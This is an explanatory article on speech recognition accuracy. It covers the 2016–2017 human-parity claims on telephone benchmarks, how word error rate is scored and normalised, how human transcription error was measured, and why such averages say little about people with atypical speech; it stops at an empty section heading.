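# Speech recognition accuracy for people with atypical speech, and the human-parity benchmarks

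## Speech recognition, telephone conversations and atypical speech

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that turns recorded or live speech into text. Dictation programs, voice assistants, in-car controls and transcription services use it, and it may be the only practical way to write for someone who cannot use a keyboard. Developers usually summarize its accuracy with the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken.

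*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) claimed that a Microsoft system had reached human parity because it made slightly fewer errors than professional transcribers on a standard set of American telephone calls. A few months later, *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) disputed this. IBM's transcribers, working more carefully on the same calls, made fewer errors than Microsoft's transcribers or either company's system.

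Telephone calls of this kind are only one type of speech. People with advanced Parkinson's disease, people who stutter and recent immigrants also dictate messages and talk to automated phone lines.

### How a recogniser works

The recognisers of 2017 were built from separate parts. Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023) list four in *End-to-End Speech Recognition*: a step that turns sound into numbers, an acoustic model, a language model and a search.

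Microsoft's 2016 system, for example, took a short slice of sound every ten milliseconds and reduced it to forty numbers describing how much energy the sound had at different frequencies. The acoustic model, which consisted of several neural networks run side by side, then scored each slice against about 9,000 sound units. There are so many units because a vowel changes with its neighbours, so the "a" in "cat" and the "a" in "man" need different ones. A pronunciation dictionary linked the units to a vocabulary of about 30,000 words. Such a dictionary lists "knife" as three sounds, without the k.

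The language model scores word sequences and takes no account of the sound. It gives "I want to go" a higher probability than "I want two go", which an acoustic model cannot tell apart. The search then looks for the sequence of words with the highest value of

P(audio | words) × P(words)

that is, how probable the sound would be if someone had spoken those words, multiplied by how probable the words are in the first place. Trying every possible sequence would take forever. The Microsoft system therefore kept the 500 best candidates for each stretch of speech and re-ranked them with stronger language models. The gain was large: with one acoustic model held fixed, better language models alone brought the error rate on the Switchboard calls, the test's conversations between strangers, down from 8.6% to 6.6%. Nearly a quarter of the errors went away with no change in how the system processed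 sound.

Both models encode expectations about speech, which affects how well the system recognizes people who speak unusually. If a speaker's tongue does not reach the position for an "n", their "knife" will not match the dictionary's pronunciation. The language model can often correct the error from context if the speaker's choice and order of words are ordinary.

Today one neural network does the whole job. Prabhavalkar and colleagues define such an end-to-end system as a single model trained as a whole, without separately built components such as the pronunciation dictionary. An encoder converts the audio into a sequence of internal representations. In the common design, a decoder then writes the transcript piece by piece, basing each piece on both the audio and the text so far, so it also does the work of the old language model. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues,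 2025) compared 86 systems on 12 datasets and found the lowest average error in systems with this design. The encoders in those systems were Conformers, networks that process the recording as a whole and also use filters to capture local detail.

Training collections grew even faster than the networks. Microsoft trained its 2016 acoustic models on about 2,000 hours of telephone speech. In *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI trained its Whisper model on 680,000 hours of internet audio, with transcripts of uneven quality. By November 2026 the collections had grown again. The *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recogniser for Mandarin, English and Chinese dialects trained on tens of millions of hours. It uses a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, to write the transcript.

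There was too much audio for people to transcribe, so the Hy ASR developers ran several existing recognisers over it, merged the outputs by voting and discarded samples that looked unreliable. This filter seems likely to remove speech that each recogniser gets wrong in a different way, so it may reduce the share of unusual voices in the training data. The developers did increase the share of Chinese dialects and difficult recording conditions in a later stage of training.

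### Training data and test data

Developers train a recogniser on training data and measure its accuracy on test data, which consists of separate recordings. The two sets must also have different speakers, because a large network can learn the characteristics of a particular voice. If that voice appears in the test, the measured error rate will be lower than the rate a new user will experience.

Collectors take trouble to keep test speakers out of the training data. *The Fisher Corpus* (Cieri, Miller and Walker, 2004) describes a period of nearly four months in which an automatic operator called only people who had not yet taken part, to secure test voices that occurred nowhere else in the collection. This slowed collection to 15 calls a day, compared with 54 afterwards. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition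 in recognising the speech of people with disabilities. The organisers assigned 369 speakers to training, 55 to development (the tuning of a system before its test) and 100 to testing, and scored only test utterances whose wording did not occur in the training data.

The Switchboard half of the telephone test behind the parity claim does not meet this standard. Saon and colleagues pointed out that 36 of its 40 speakers also appear in the training data, some in as many as eight conversations, and that acoustic models are very good at memorising speech patterns. Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, checked the effect on the Microsoft system, which made 7.5% errors on the four new speakers and 5.9% on the familiar ones. Human transcribers, who had not been trained on any of the speakers, showed almost the same gap, 7.7% against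 6.0%, so the four were apparently just harder to understand.

This control makes a large effect unlikely, but four people are too few to rule out a small one. The comparison also cannot show how much familiarity would help with a voice very different from the rest of the training data.

Nobody has a list of the speakers in audio from the open web. The Hy ASR developers removed test utterances from their training data, along with near-duplicates in sound or wording, but other recordings of the test speakers could still be there.

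### Why conversation became the hard test

DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded a series of increasingly difficult recognition tasks. According to Xiong and colleagues, the series began with sentences that had a small vocabulary and a controlled grammar, then moved to newspaper text read aloud, broadcast news, and finally telephone conversation. By 2016 they already counted carefully read newspaper speech among the tasks on which machines had reached human level.

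Conversation remained difficult for speech recognition systems for longer because it is unplanned. Speakers hesitate, restart and correct themselves mid-sentence. In a sample call printed in the Linguistic Data Consortium's *SWITCHBOARD* manual, a caller describes the air over downtown Dallas: "I mean you drive by and you can just, you can see it." People also shorten their words and leave out what the other person already knows. Telephone calls add further difficulties, which Cieri and colleagues list as a narrow frequency range, noise, echo, distortion and differences between handsets.

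Three collections of such calls matter for the parity claim. One is Switchboard, which Texas Instruments recorded in 1990 and 1991. *Switchboard-1 Release 2* (Godfrey and Holliman, 1993) describes about 2,400 calls, some 260 hours, among 543 people from all over the United States. When a participant rang in, a computer dialled a second one and proposed one of about 70 topics, such as fishing, gardening or the federal budget. *Many Uses, Many Annotations for Large Speech Corpora* (Graff and Bird) counts 520 speakers, with an average of about nine calls each, so one voice could easily end up in both training and test data.

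Fisher, which the Linguistic Data Consortium began in earnest in December 2002, followed the same idea on a larger scale, except that its computer started most of the calls. In just over eleven months it collected 16,454 calls of about ten minutes each, totalling 2,742 hours, mostly between strangers on an assigned topic. Participants typically made one to three calls each. The organisers recruited across the main US dialect regions and also admitted Canadians and non-native speakers. To get through the volume, transcribers spent roughly six hours on each hour of speech, compared with about twenty for careful transcription.

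*CALLHOME American English Second Edition* (Canavan, Graff and colleagues, 2026) describes 120 calls, about 56 hours in total, between native speakers of American English, with no set topic. Most callers phoned relatives or close friends, and 90 of the calls went from North America to other countries, according to Princeton University's *CALLHOME American English Speech* page. Cieri and colleagues call these conversations "challengingly natural and intimate".

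The test that Microsoft and IBM used dates from 2000. It consists of 20 Switchboard and 20 CallHome conversations, under four hours of speech altogether, according to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *2000 HUB5 English Evaluation Transcripts* page. IBM's training data contained 262 hours of Switchboard, 1,698 hours of Fisher and 15 hours of CallHome, so less than 1% of it came from people talking to their families. Saon and colleagues gave this mismatch between the training and test data as one reason their system did much worse on the CallHome half.

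### Atypical speech and accents

Atypical speech differs from most people's speech because of a disability or health condition. These conditions have little else in common, and they disrupt speech at different points between thought and sound.

Dysarthria is impaired control of the muscles used in speaking, which are in the lips, tongue, throat and chest. Common causes are Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy, stroke and ALS, which destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. Zheng and colleagues describe the type most common in Parkinson's disease as quiet and flat in pitch, with reduced mouth movements and a voice that is often breathy or even a whisper. Cerebral palsy often makes speech slow and strained. In ALS, speech tends to become slurred and nasal and then gets worse, so a recogniser that works for someone this year may fail next year. Speech also varies among people with the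 same diagnosis. Most speakers in the competition had Parkinson's disease, but some participants spoke extremely fast, others extremely slowly, and seven produced very long runs of stuttering.

People who stutter know what they want to say but have trouble saying it fluently. They repeat a sound ("b-b-b-ball"), stretch it ("sssun") or block, which means the mouth is in position but no sound comes out. A speech recogniser can treat a block as the end of a sentence.

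Aphasia is a language disorder that usually follows a stroke, and the speech muscles may work normally. Some people with aphasia speak in short, effortful bursts of nouns and verbs, without the small grammatical words. Others speak fluently but use wrong or invented words. A language model can cause recognition errors on such speech because it favors probable words, and the speaker may have said an improbable one.

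People who have been deaf from birth or early childhood learn to speak while hearing little or nothing of their own voice. Their vowels may be less distinct from one another than a hearing speaker's, they may drop consonants, especially at the ends of words, and their pitch and rhythm may be unusual. Their speech ranges from easy for any stranger to follow to understandable only by family members. In people with Down syndrome, low muscle tone, the shape of the mouth and frequent hearing loss all affect speech. They often simplify or leave out consonants, not always in the same way when they repeat a word, and many also stutter.

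An accent is a regular pattern of pronunciation that a speaker shares with people from the same region, ethnic community or first language, as when a Spanish speaker says "eschool" for "school". Everyone has an accent, and it is not a speech impairment. Like atypical speech, an accent can raise a recogniser's error rate because the training data contains too few similar voices. A speaker can have both, such as a Texan whose speech is affected by Parkinson's disease.

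Many people have atypical speech. By the usual estimate, about one adult in a hundred stutters, and Parkinson's disease affects several million people worldwide, many of whom find their speech changing as the disease progresses. The total for all speech disabilities depends heavily on how a survey defines them. Counting only people whom strangers often fail to understand gives a much smaller figure than counting everyone with a diagnosis that affects speech.

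Recordings of these speakers are scarce by comparison. According to Zheng and colleagues, UA-Speech was the largest public English collection suited to repeatable training and testing on dysarthric speech from 2008 to 2023. It holds 22 hours of speech from 16 people, less than a hundredth of the hours in Fisher. The Speech Accessibility Project at the University of Illinois, which supplied the competition's data, had released over 400 hours by April 2024, but about three quarters of that came from people with Parkinson's disease.

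The human-parity claim is based on 40 telephone conversations from the test from 2000. The average error rate on those calls is weak evidence of how well speech recognition works for people with atypical speech.

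## How word error rate is computed

To score a transcript, a program compares two texts. The reference transcript is the one it treats as correct. The hypothesis is the text under test, and either a machine or a person may have written it. Word error rate (WER) is

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted (missing) words, I the number of inserted (extra) words and N the number of words in the reference. Getting from two texts to this number takes four steps: normalise, align, count and divide.

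### One sentence, step by step

Suppose someone dictates "I want to call my sister after lunch" and the recogniser returns "I want call my system after a lunch."

The program first normalises both texts, which means removing differences that nobody would call recognition errors. Here it drops the capital letters and the full stop, because otherwise "lunch." and "lunch" would be different words. Then it has to work out which words correspond. Comparing first word with first word, second with second and so on gives a silly result, since the missing "to" shifts the words after it and five of the eight positions no longer match. The alignment step finds a better pairing:

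| Reference | i | want | to | call | my | sister | after | | lunch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | i | want | | call | my | system | after | a | lunch |
| Error | | | deletion | | | substitution | | insertion | |

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the telephone test behind the parity claims. Its scoring program, sclite, finds such pairings by choosing the alignment with the lowest total penalty, counting 0 for a match, 3 for an insertion or deletion, and 4 for a substitution. It fills in a grid with one row for each reference word and one column for each hypothesis word. Each cell holds the lowest penalty for aligning the two texts up to that point, which sclite calculates from the neighbouring cells. A step down is a deletion, a step to the right is an insertion, and a diagonal step is a match or a substitution. The last cell holds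 the total, which is 10 in this example. Treating "sister" as missing and "system" as extra would raise the total to 12, so the program pairs them.

The penalties only help to choose the alignment. In the final count every error weighs the same, so the rate is 3/8, or 37.5%.

Sometimes even a careful transcriber cannot tell what the speaker said. The reference can then list alternatives, such as "what are" and "what're", and either one counts as correct. For a mumbled "the", one alternative can be no word at all.

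The rate can exceed 100%. If someone says "lights on" and the recogniser writes "like some of these songs", the program counts two substitutions and three insertions against a reference of two words, which makes 250%. A blank transcript would have scored 100%. In *Too Good to Be True* (2026), a study of software that removes noise from speech, Whisper sometimes repeated itself in a loop, and its word accuracy (100% minus WER) fell as low as −2061%, or more than 21 errors for every word in the reference. A few such outputs can dominate an average, so some tests of atypical speech cap the rate at 100%.

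### Normalisation can change the ranking

Many developers normalise transcripts with the code that OpenAI published alongside Whisper. For English, it expands contractions, changes British spellings to American ones and writes numbers as digits. This usually works, but *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (Kacprzak and Fraś, 2026) collects correct transcripts that were scored as wrong because of the code. When the reference was "It's twelve twenty-five" and the hypothesis was "It's 12:25", the code produced "1225" from one and "12 25" from the other, for an error rate of 66%. It deleted "mm", the abbreviation for millimetre, because it treats "mm" as a hesitation sound. It also merged the spoken list "Thousand, million, two, thousand, two" into the single number 3002, and a perfect transcript of the list had an error rate of 500%.

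For languages other than English, the code does little more than remove capitals and punctuation. On recordings from the Polish parliament, Whisper's word error rate was 15.3% against a reference that spelled out numbers. It fell to 13.3% after Kacprzak and Fraś converted the numbers in both the reference and Whisper's output to digits. Normalising numbers can also change N. Spelled out, the year 1984 is one word in German, three in English and six in French, but in digits it is one word in all three.

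Two percentage points is often more than the difference between competing systems. Kacprzak and Fraś also ran Whisper on English recordings with a prompt full of spelled-out numbers, which led it to spell out numbers too. Before number normalisation, the prompted version seemed slightly better than ordinary Whisper, with a word error rate of 8.38% against 8.46%. After normalisation it was clearly worse, at 8.36% against 7.87%.

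A more generous normaliser removes more false errors but also hides some real ones. *mu-bench* (2026), a multilingual test, examined about 20,000 machine transcripts that differed from the reference before normalisation. Whisper's normaliser made 23% of them identical to the reference, while the test's own method, which uses a language model, made 49% identical. The language model also rewrote 12 of the 263 errors that human raters had judged significant, so the score did not count them.

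Normalisation can also remove words that matter in a conversation. *AfriSwitch* (2026), a benchmark of African speech that mixes languages, deletes "um", "uhhuh" and similar sounds before scoring. *ASR-Style Transcript Normalization Removes Useful Pragmatic Signal for Dialogue Act Classification* (2026) tested how normalisation affects programs that label what each utterance does in a conversation, such as asking a question or agreeing. Heavy normalisation made every neural model worse on every collection of conversations, although removing only the fillers had mixed effects on Switchboard. The choice of what to delete affects the score much more for a person who stutters, and some researchers keep two references, one with the disfluencies and one without.

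### Pooling words or averaging speakers

One way to combine results from the thousands of utterances in a test is pooling, which divides the total number of errors by the total number of reference words. NIST (2000) pooled the telephone test results this way, over 42,993 words. The best single system in March 2000, from Cambridge University, had 15.2% substitutions, 7.7% deletions and 2.5% insertions, for a total of 25.4%.

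The alternative is to calculate a rate for each speaker and average the rates. Say Ann speaks 900 words and the recogniser makes 45 errors, or 5%. Ben, whose speech is slow and effortful, speaks 100 words, and the recogniser makes 40 errors, or 40%. The pooled rate is 85/1,000, or 8.5%, while the average over the two speakers is 22.5%. The pooled rate estimates the share of words in a set of recordings that will be wrong, and the speaker average estimates the error rate a randomly chosen user can expect. If people with speech disabilities say less in a test than other speakers, their error rates have less effect on the pooled rate.

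Some researchers average over utterances instead, which gives a one-word "yeah" as much weight as a long sentence. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, recommend averaging within each speaker first and then across speakers. Otherwise the most talkative people have the most influence on a group's score. One person's utterances are also not independent observations, because a voice that is hard to recognise once is likely to be hard to recognise again.

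*Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* (2021) demonstrates the problem with simulated data. Two groups of speakers had the same underlying error rate of about 5%, though individual speakers varied. The usual method, which ignores which speaker produced each utterance, found a difference between the groups far too often. These false alarms became more frequent with fewer speakers or more variation among them. A statistical model that included the individual speakers kept the false alarm rate close to the intended 5%.

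Herron and colleagues calculate that detecting a gap of 10 percentage points between two groups whose members typically vary by 15 points requires about 35 speakers in each group. Recording more speech from the same people does not reduce that number much. They also suggest that leaving out extreme speakers can make sense when a group is small. That is risky advice for research on speech disabilities, where the extreme speakers may be the ones who most need a working recogniser.

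### NIST's rules for telephone calls

NIST had to decide what counts as a word and what counts as an error in messy conversation. NIST's *The 1997 Hub-5NE Evaluation Plan* (1997) sets the rules for a related test in Arabic, German, Mandarin and Spanish, and the English test of 2000 followed the same general approach.

The organisers supply the start and end time of each speaker's turn, so a system does not have to work out when someone is talking. Periods when both people talk at once do not count towards the error rate under the 1997 plan.

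All hesitation sounds count as the same optional word. If the reference has "um", a hypothesis with "uh" is correct, and leaving the word out is not counted as an error. Only a different word, such as "a", is an error. The same applies to words the speaker broke off and words the transcriber could only guess.

A backchannel is a sound, such as "uh-huh", that a listener makes to show attention. Before alignment, the software applies NIST's mapping file, a list of replacement rules that reduces the different spellings of "uh-huh" to one form and converts hesitation sounds to a single marker. Backchannels are not optional, so leaving out an "uh-huh" still counts as a deletion.

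The rules also expand contractions, turning "I'm" into "I am", so a single misheard contraction can produce two errors. Confusing words that sound alike, such as writing "two" for "to", counts as an error.

Because hesitations are optional, a system does best if it never writes "um". Suppose it has made 50 errors in 1,000 words, a rate of 5%. If it correctly writes an "um", the word count rises to 1,001 and the rate falls to 4.995%, whereas a wrong "um" raises the rate to 5.1%, a loss twenty times the possible gain. Under the 1997 plan, a correct "um" brings no gain, because the hesitation counts toward the word total whether or not the system writes it.

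Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft applied this rule by deleting all hesitations from their system's output before scoring. The system's most common remaining substitution was transcribing a hesitation as a backchannel, which happened 29 times in the Switchboard calls and 45 times in the CallHome calls. A backchannel such as "uh-huh" tells the other person to go on, while a hesitation such as "uh" shows that the speaker has not finished. This confusion added only about 0.2 percentage points to the word error rate.

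Different interpretations of the scoring rules can change whether people or machines have the lower word error rate. In *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription*, Mansfield, Ng and colleagues (2021) rescored transcripts that Stolcke and Droppo had used to compare Microsoft's system with professional transcribers. On the CallHome calls, Stolcke and Droppo had reported error rates of 13.3% for the people and 13.6% for the machine. Mansfield and colleagues followed NIST's plan closely but counted each contraction as one word, and got 14.0% for the people and 12.9% for the machine. Two of their three significance tests showed no significant difference between people and machine. They could not reproduce the earlier figures because Stolcke and Droppo had not described their data cleaning in detail.

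### The Switchboard test rescored

The reference transcripts are also made by people and contain mistakes. In 1997 NIST expected "some ambiguous cases and outright errors" in them, but judged that repeated checking was not worthwhile while recognisers still made so many errors. Graff and Bird scored an early release of the Switchboard transcripts against a later revision and found 7.2% word errors, with individual calls ranging from 0.8% to 27.9%. A good part of these errors came from word fragments and from spellings such as "uh-hum" for "uh-huh". Such flaws hardly matter for a system with 25% errors, but they could account for much of the score of a system with 5%.

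In *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) measured how much of the score came from the reference transcripts and the scoring rules. They collected transcripts of the Switchboard half of the 2000 test from six recognisers, including a research system from IBM and commercial services from Google and Microsoft. A professional linguist listened to the calls and corrected the references. Most of the changes were to contractions, because the script supplied with the test had expanded all of them in the references. The linguist wrote down the form the speaker had used in each case.

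The researchers then changed the scoring rules one at a time. Each row of this table adds one change to those in the rows above and gives the resulting WER in per cent.

| Scoring | IBM research system | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original references and mapping file | 4.63 | 11.10 | 8.62 |
| Mapping file of 2003 | 4.40 | 10.88 | 7.96 |
| Mapping file of 2004 | 4.39 | 10.86 | 7.95 |
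| Corrected references | 2.72 | 8.65 | 6.08 |
| Contractions may count as one word or two | 2.63 | 8.41 | 5.79 |
| Hesitations deleted from the output | 2.45 | 8.41 | 5.30 |
| Backchannels optional | 2.43 | 7.55 | 4.54 |
| Backchannels deleted from the output | 2.37 | 7.55 | 4.54 |
| Each side of a call aligned as one long text | 2.30 | 6.42 | 4.50 |

The IBM system's error rate fell by half, although nobody had changed the recogniser. The corrected references account for more than two thirds of the drop. Google's service gained more from the changes to the rules. It never writes hesitations or backchannels, and under NIST's rules each missing "uh-huh" had counted as an error. Its rate fell further, from 6.42% to 5.09%, when it was given a file marking where each utterance begins and ends, as in NIST's test, but real users do not have such a file.

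Faria and colleagues also bought transcripts of the same calls from commercial human services. TranscribeMe's "verbatim" service had the lowest error rate, 4.33%, followed by Rev.com at 4.84%, cielo24 at 11.72%, and TranscribeMe's cheaper "first draft" service at 12.95%. The last two did not identify who was speaking, so the researchers had to score them against a merged reference that may have mixed up some overlapping speech, which could have raised their error rates.

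IBM's system was thus well ahead of every human service, but the comparison was not quite even. The system had the utterance boundaries, and the IBM researchers had acknowledged that most of the test speakers were also in their training data and that they had tuned settings on the test itself. The human services could hear both sides of each call, and the linguist who corrected the references could consult the services' transcripts but none from the machines.

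The "oracle" in the paper's title refers to a different calculation, in which somebody who knows the right answer picks the best of a recogniser's candidate transcripts. For a baseline system built with open-source software, this reduced the error rate from 5.79% to 0.18%. The right words were nearly always among the candidates, so most of the errors came from choosing the wrong one.

### Precision and recall

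Faria and colleagues propose two further measures, where C is the number of correct words:

precision = C / (C + S + I)

recall = C / (C + S + D)

Precision is the share of the words in the transcript that are correct. Recall is the share of the words in the reference that are correctly transcribed. In the example about the sister, six words are correct, one is a substitution, one an insertion and one a deletion, so both measures are 6/8, or 75%. If the recogniser had left out "system" and "a", precision would be 100% and recall would still be 75%.

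On the Switchboard calls, the two measures bring out a difference between people and machines:

| Transcriber | WER (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Price per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM research system | 2.30 | 98.1 | 98.1 | not sold |
| Microsoft | 4.50 | 96.4 | 96.0 | 3.3¢ |
| Amazon | 5.01 | 96.1 | 96.2 | 4.8¢ |
| Google | 6.42 | 95.3 | 94.3 | 7.2¢ |
| TranscribeMe, verbatim | 4.33 | 97.5 | 96.2 | $2.75 |
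| Rev.com | 4.84 | 97.3 | 95.7 | $1.25 |
| cielo24 | 11.72 | 97.2 | 89.1 | $2.00 |
| TranscribeMe, first draft | 12.95 | 97.3 | 87.7 | $0.79 |

The worst human service has three times the error rate of the best, but all four have almost the same precision. The words they transcribed were about equally reliable, but cielo24 and the TranscribeMe first draft left more out. Cielo24 has a far worse WER than Google's service but better precision, and only the IBM system has better precision than the human services.

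Mansfield and colleagues found the same pattern in Microsoft's transcripts, where people and the machine had similar error rates. The machine left out fewer words than people did (31% fewer on Switchboard and 49% fewer on CallHome) but more often wrote a wrong word. People tended to skip sounds such as "uh-huh", which convey little to a reader. The machine probably wrote more because developers tune the balance between insertions and deletions to minimize WER, whereas a transcriber who is unsure may prefer to write nothing.

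Precision can be misleading on its own, since a transcriber who wrote down only one correct word per sentence would score 100%. A listener who catches half of what a person with severe dysarthria says, and writes only those words, would have high precision but a recall of 50%, and the speaker's message would not have got across.

### Which words, and whose

None of these figures reflects which word is wrong. In the example, "after a lunch" is harmless and "call my system" ruins the request, but each adds 12.5 points to the WER. NIST's program can weight words individually, but the standard count weights them equally. Borgholt, Havtorn and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Text-to-Text Alignment Algorithm for Better Evaluation of Modern Speech Recognition Systems* that recent gains on benchmarks often come from frequent words that carry little meaning. A system can therefore lower its WER by recognizing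 "the" and "and" more accurately while still getting names and rare technical terms wrong, even when they matter more, as a drug's name does in a message to a doctor.

A single rate also doesn't show how errors are spread among speakers. In a test with 40 people who each say the same number of words, one recogniser could make 6% errors on everyone, while another makes 4% on 38 people and 44% on the other two. Both have a WER of 6%, and averaging by speaker gives the same figure. Only the individual results would show that the second recogniser is close to useless for two of the people. NIST's results from 2000 included a file for each system with the mean, median and standard deviation across speakers, but Xiong and colleagues announced human parity with one error rate for the Switchboard calls and one for the CallHome calls.

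## How human transcription error was measured

Xiong and colleagues based their parity claim on two human error rates, 5.9% for the Switchboard calls and 11.3% for the CallHome calls. Those rates depend on who transcribed the calls and under what conditions, and IBM's transcribers had different error rates on the same recordings. Before these tests, researchers had mostly relied on a single figure of 4%.

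### The 4% figure

The figure for human error on the Switchboard telephone calls goes back to *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997), a review that compared people with recognisers on material ranging from spoken digits to telephone calls. Court reporters and temporary employees had transcribed the Switchboard calls. Linguists and speech scientists then checked over 14,000 words of these transcripts by listening repeatedly to both sides of each call, looking at the waveform, and voting on words that were faint, fast or partly covered by the other speaker. The average error rate was 4%. Lippmann's source is a 1996 personal communication from A. Martin.

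Stolcke and Droppo point out that there is no further data behind that reference. Readers therefore can't check which calls the experts reviewed or what they counted as an error. This hardly mattered in 1997, because the recogniser in Lippmann's comparison had an error rate of 43% on Switchboard calls, and the conclusion would have been the same if the human rate had been 8%.

Other checks found higher error rates. ISIP (1998), a Mississippi State University group that was correcting the whole Switchboard collection, estimated an 8% error rate in the existing transcripts. One of its newly trained checkers had an error rate below 1% on a fairly clean conversation. The 4% figure may also be too low because the experts were checking finished transcripts, and people easily hear what is already on the page.

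By 2016, recognisers were close enough to human accuracy that it mattered whether human transcribers' error rate was 4% or 5.9%. Saon and colleagues at IBM ran their own experiment partly because Microsoft's 5.9% estimate seemed high compared with 4%.

### Two careful transcripts of the same calls

The Linguistic Data Consortium, which produced transcripts for testing recognisers, measured how much two careful transcribers disagreed. It did so because a DARPA programme had set a target error rate of 5.6% for 2007, low enough for flaws in the reference transcripts to matter. For careful transcription, the consortium aimed at a reference "as good as a human can make it" (Glenn and Strassel, 2005).

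*What is Quality?* (Cieri, 2006) describes a test in which two annotators independently transcribed the same 36 calls. Each divided the audio into segments, typed a verbatim transcript and went over it a second time. Careful transcription of this kind took more than 30 hours of labour per hour of audio. The consortium then scored one transcript against the other and found an error rate of 4.1%, or 4.5% with the roles reversed, because the rate depends on which transcript serves as the reference.

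Transcripts from WordWave, a commercial service, differed from the two careful transcripts by 6.3% and 6.6%, and the consortium's own quick transcripts differed from the careful ones by 6.5% and 6.2%. Neither set was accurate enough to meet DARPA's target for machines.

Glenn, Strassel and colleagues (2010), in *Transcription Methods for Consistency, Volume and Efficiency*, extended the comparison to three languages and five kinds of speech. Transcribers agreed more when the speech was planned rather than spontaneous, and when they worked carefully. For telephone calls, Stolcke and Droppo report the consortium's disagreement rates as 4.1% to 4.5% for careful transcription and 9.6% for quick transcription. The 9.6% is well above the 6.2% to 6.5% in the earlier test, probably because it compares quick transcripts with each other, so errors in both count.

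Cieri warns that agreement is not the same as accuracy, since two people can make the same mistake or differ where neither is wrong. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (Zayats, Tran and colleagues, 2019) reports that the consortium classed 95% of the discrepancies between careful transcripts as judgement calls involving contractions, rapid or difficult speech, or disfluencies. Cieri proposed marking such passages as unclear and leaving them out of the scoring.

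The consortium made two further calculations that show how much the 4.1% depends on scoring choices. Leaving out word fragments and filled pauses such as "um" lowered the rate by 1.5 percentage points, and scoring against five independent transcripts lowered it by 2.3. Scoring for the 2000 telephone test already ignores missing fragments and hesitations, so a comparable figure for that test would be nearer 2.6% than 4.1%. Disagreement was lower for broadcast news, at 1.3%, and fell to 0.9% with a later version of NIST's mapping file.

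### Microsoft's and IBM's experiments

Microsoft sent a large transcription vendor dozens of hours of recordings every week. One week, Xiong and colleagues added the test calls to the list without telling the transcribers that the calls were special. As usual, one person typed the transcript from scratch and a second listened through to correct it. The aim was to measure professionals "going about their normal everyday business".

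The vendor received the audio in the same form as the recogniser, cut into short segments from one side of the call. This made transcription easier because the other speaker's voice was absent, but harder because the transcriber often could not hear what the speaker was replying to.

IBM's experiment was more elaborate. Its transcription provider, Appen, chose three transcribers and a senior checker for the quality of their past work. All four were native speakers of US English, and they studied the Linguistic Data Consortium's guidelines on details such as contractions, hyphens, spelled abbreviations and partial words. Each transcriber independently transcribed all the calls, listening three or four times and spending 12 to 14 hours per hour of audio. The senior checker then listened to the audio once or twice more for each transcript, which took another 1.7 to 2 hours per hour of audio.

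Saon and colleagues published each transcriber's error rate before and after the check. The table gives these rates as percentages, with averages and Microsoft's result added for comparison.

| Transcriber | Switchboard, before check | Switchboard, after check | CallHome, before check | CallHome, after check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, transcriber 1 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| IBM, transcriber 2 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 6.8 |
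| IBM, transcriber 3 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| IBM, average of the three | 5.7 | 5.3 | 7.9 | 7.4 |
| Microsoft's vendor | not reported | 5.9 | not reported | 11.3 |

IBM measured human performance by the error rates of the best transcriber whose work had been checked, which were 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. The researchers had expected a rate closer to 4% on Switchboard and a much higher one on CallHome.

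### Why the results differ

On Switchboard, the two companies measured similar human error rates. The vendor's 5.9% is within the range of error rates for IBM's transcribers before the check and 0.6 points above their average after it. On CallHome, even IBM's least accurate transcriber had an error rate before the check that was 2.6 points lower than that of the vendor's two-person process.

Differences in effort explain some of the gap between the IBM and Microsoft human error rates. Each IBM transcript had four to six listening passes. Stolcke and Droppo's count of 12 to 18 is the total for three transcripts. IBM's senior checker lowered the error rate by about half a percentage point on average, but Microsoft's vendor also had a second listener, so having a check cannot explain the gap. The time the vendor's staff spent per hour of audio is not public.

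Choosing the best transcriber after scoring also lowers the reported human error rate. The effect was small here, at 0.2 percentage points on Switchboard and 0.6 on CallHome compared with the average of the three transcribers. Transcriber 2 had the lowest rate in all four columns, which suggests skill more than luck. However, the lead on Switchboard after the check was only 0.1 points, or about 20 words.

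Knowing the conventions helps in a way that has little to do with hearing. The consortium's guidelines also governed the reference transcripts, so IBM's transcribers had learned to write things down as the reference did. Microsoft's had no special instructions, and the researchers made up for this afterwards by normalising the transcripts to match the reference. Stolcke and Droppo admit that they did this partly by trial and error, which amounted to "cheating" in favour of the people. Mansfield and colleagues, who normalised differently, scored the same Switchboard transcripts at 7.0%. (The 13.3% in their CallHome comparison appears to be an average over speakers, whereas Microsoft's 11.3% pools all the words.)

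The most likely reason for the CallHome gap is conversational context. IBM's transcribers could hear the entire call, according to a personal communication from the IBM researchers to Stolcke and Droppo. Someone who hears a whole call gets used to the voices and picks up the names and topics. This helps more with calls between relatives, who explain less to each other than strangers do. In the CallHome calls, Microsoft's transcribers wrote the name "Bentsy" as "Bensi" seven times, and IBM's best transcriber wrote it as "Benji" ten times.

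Microsoft's arrangement was fair in the sense that people and machine both worked without context from earlier utterances, but it kept people from using an ability that the machine lacked. Neither company tested the same transcribers with and without the full conversation, so how much the missing context affected human error is unknown.

### The words people leave out

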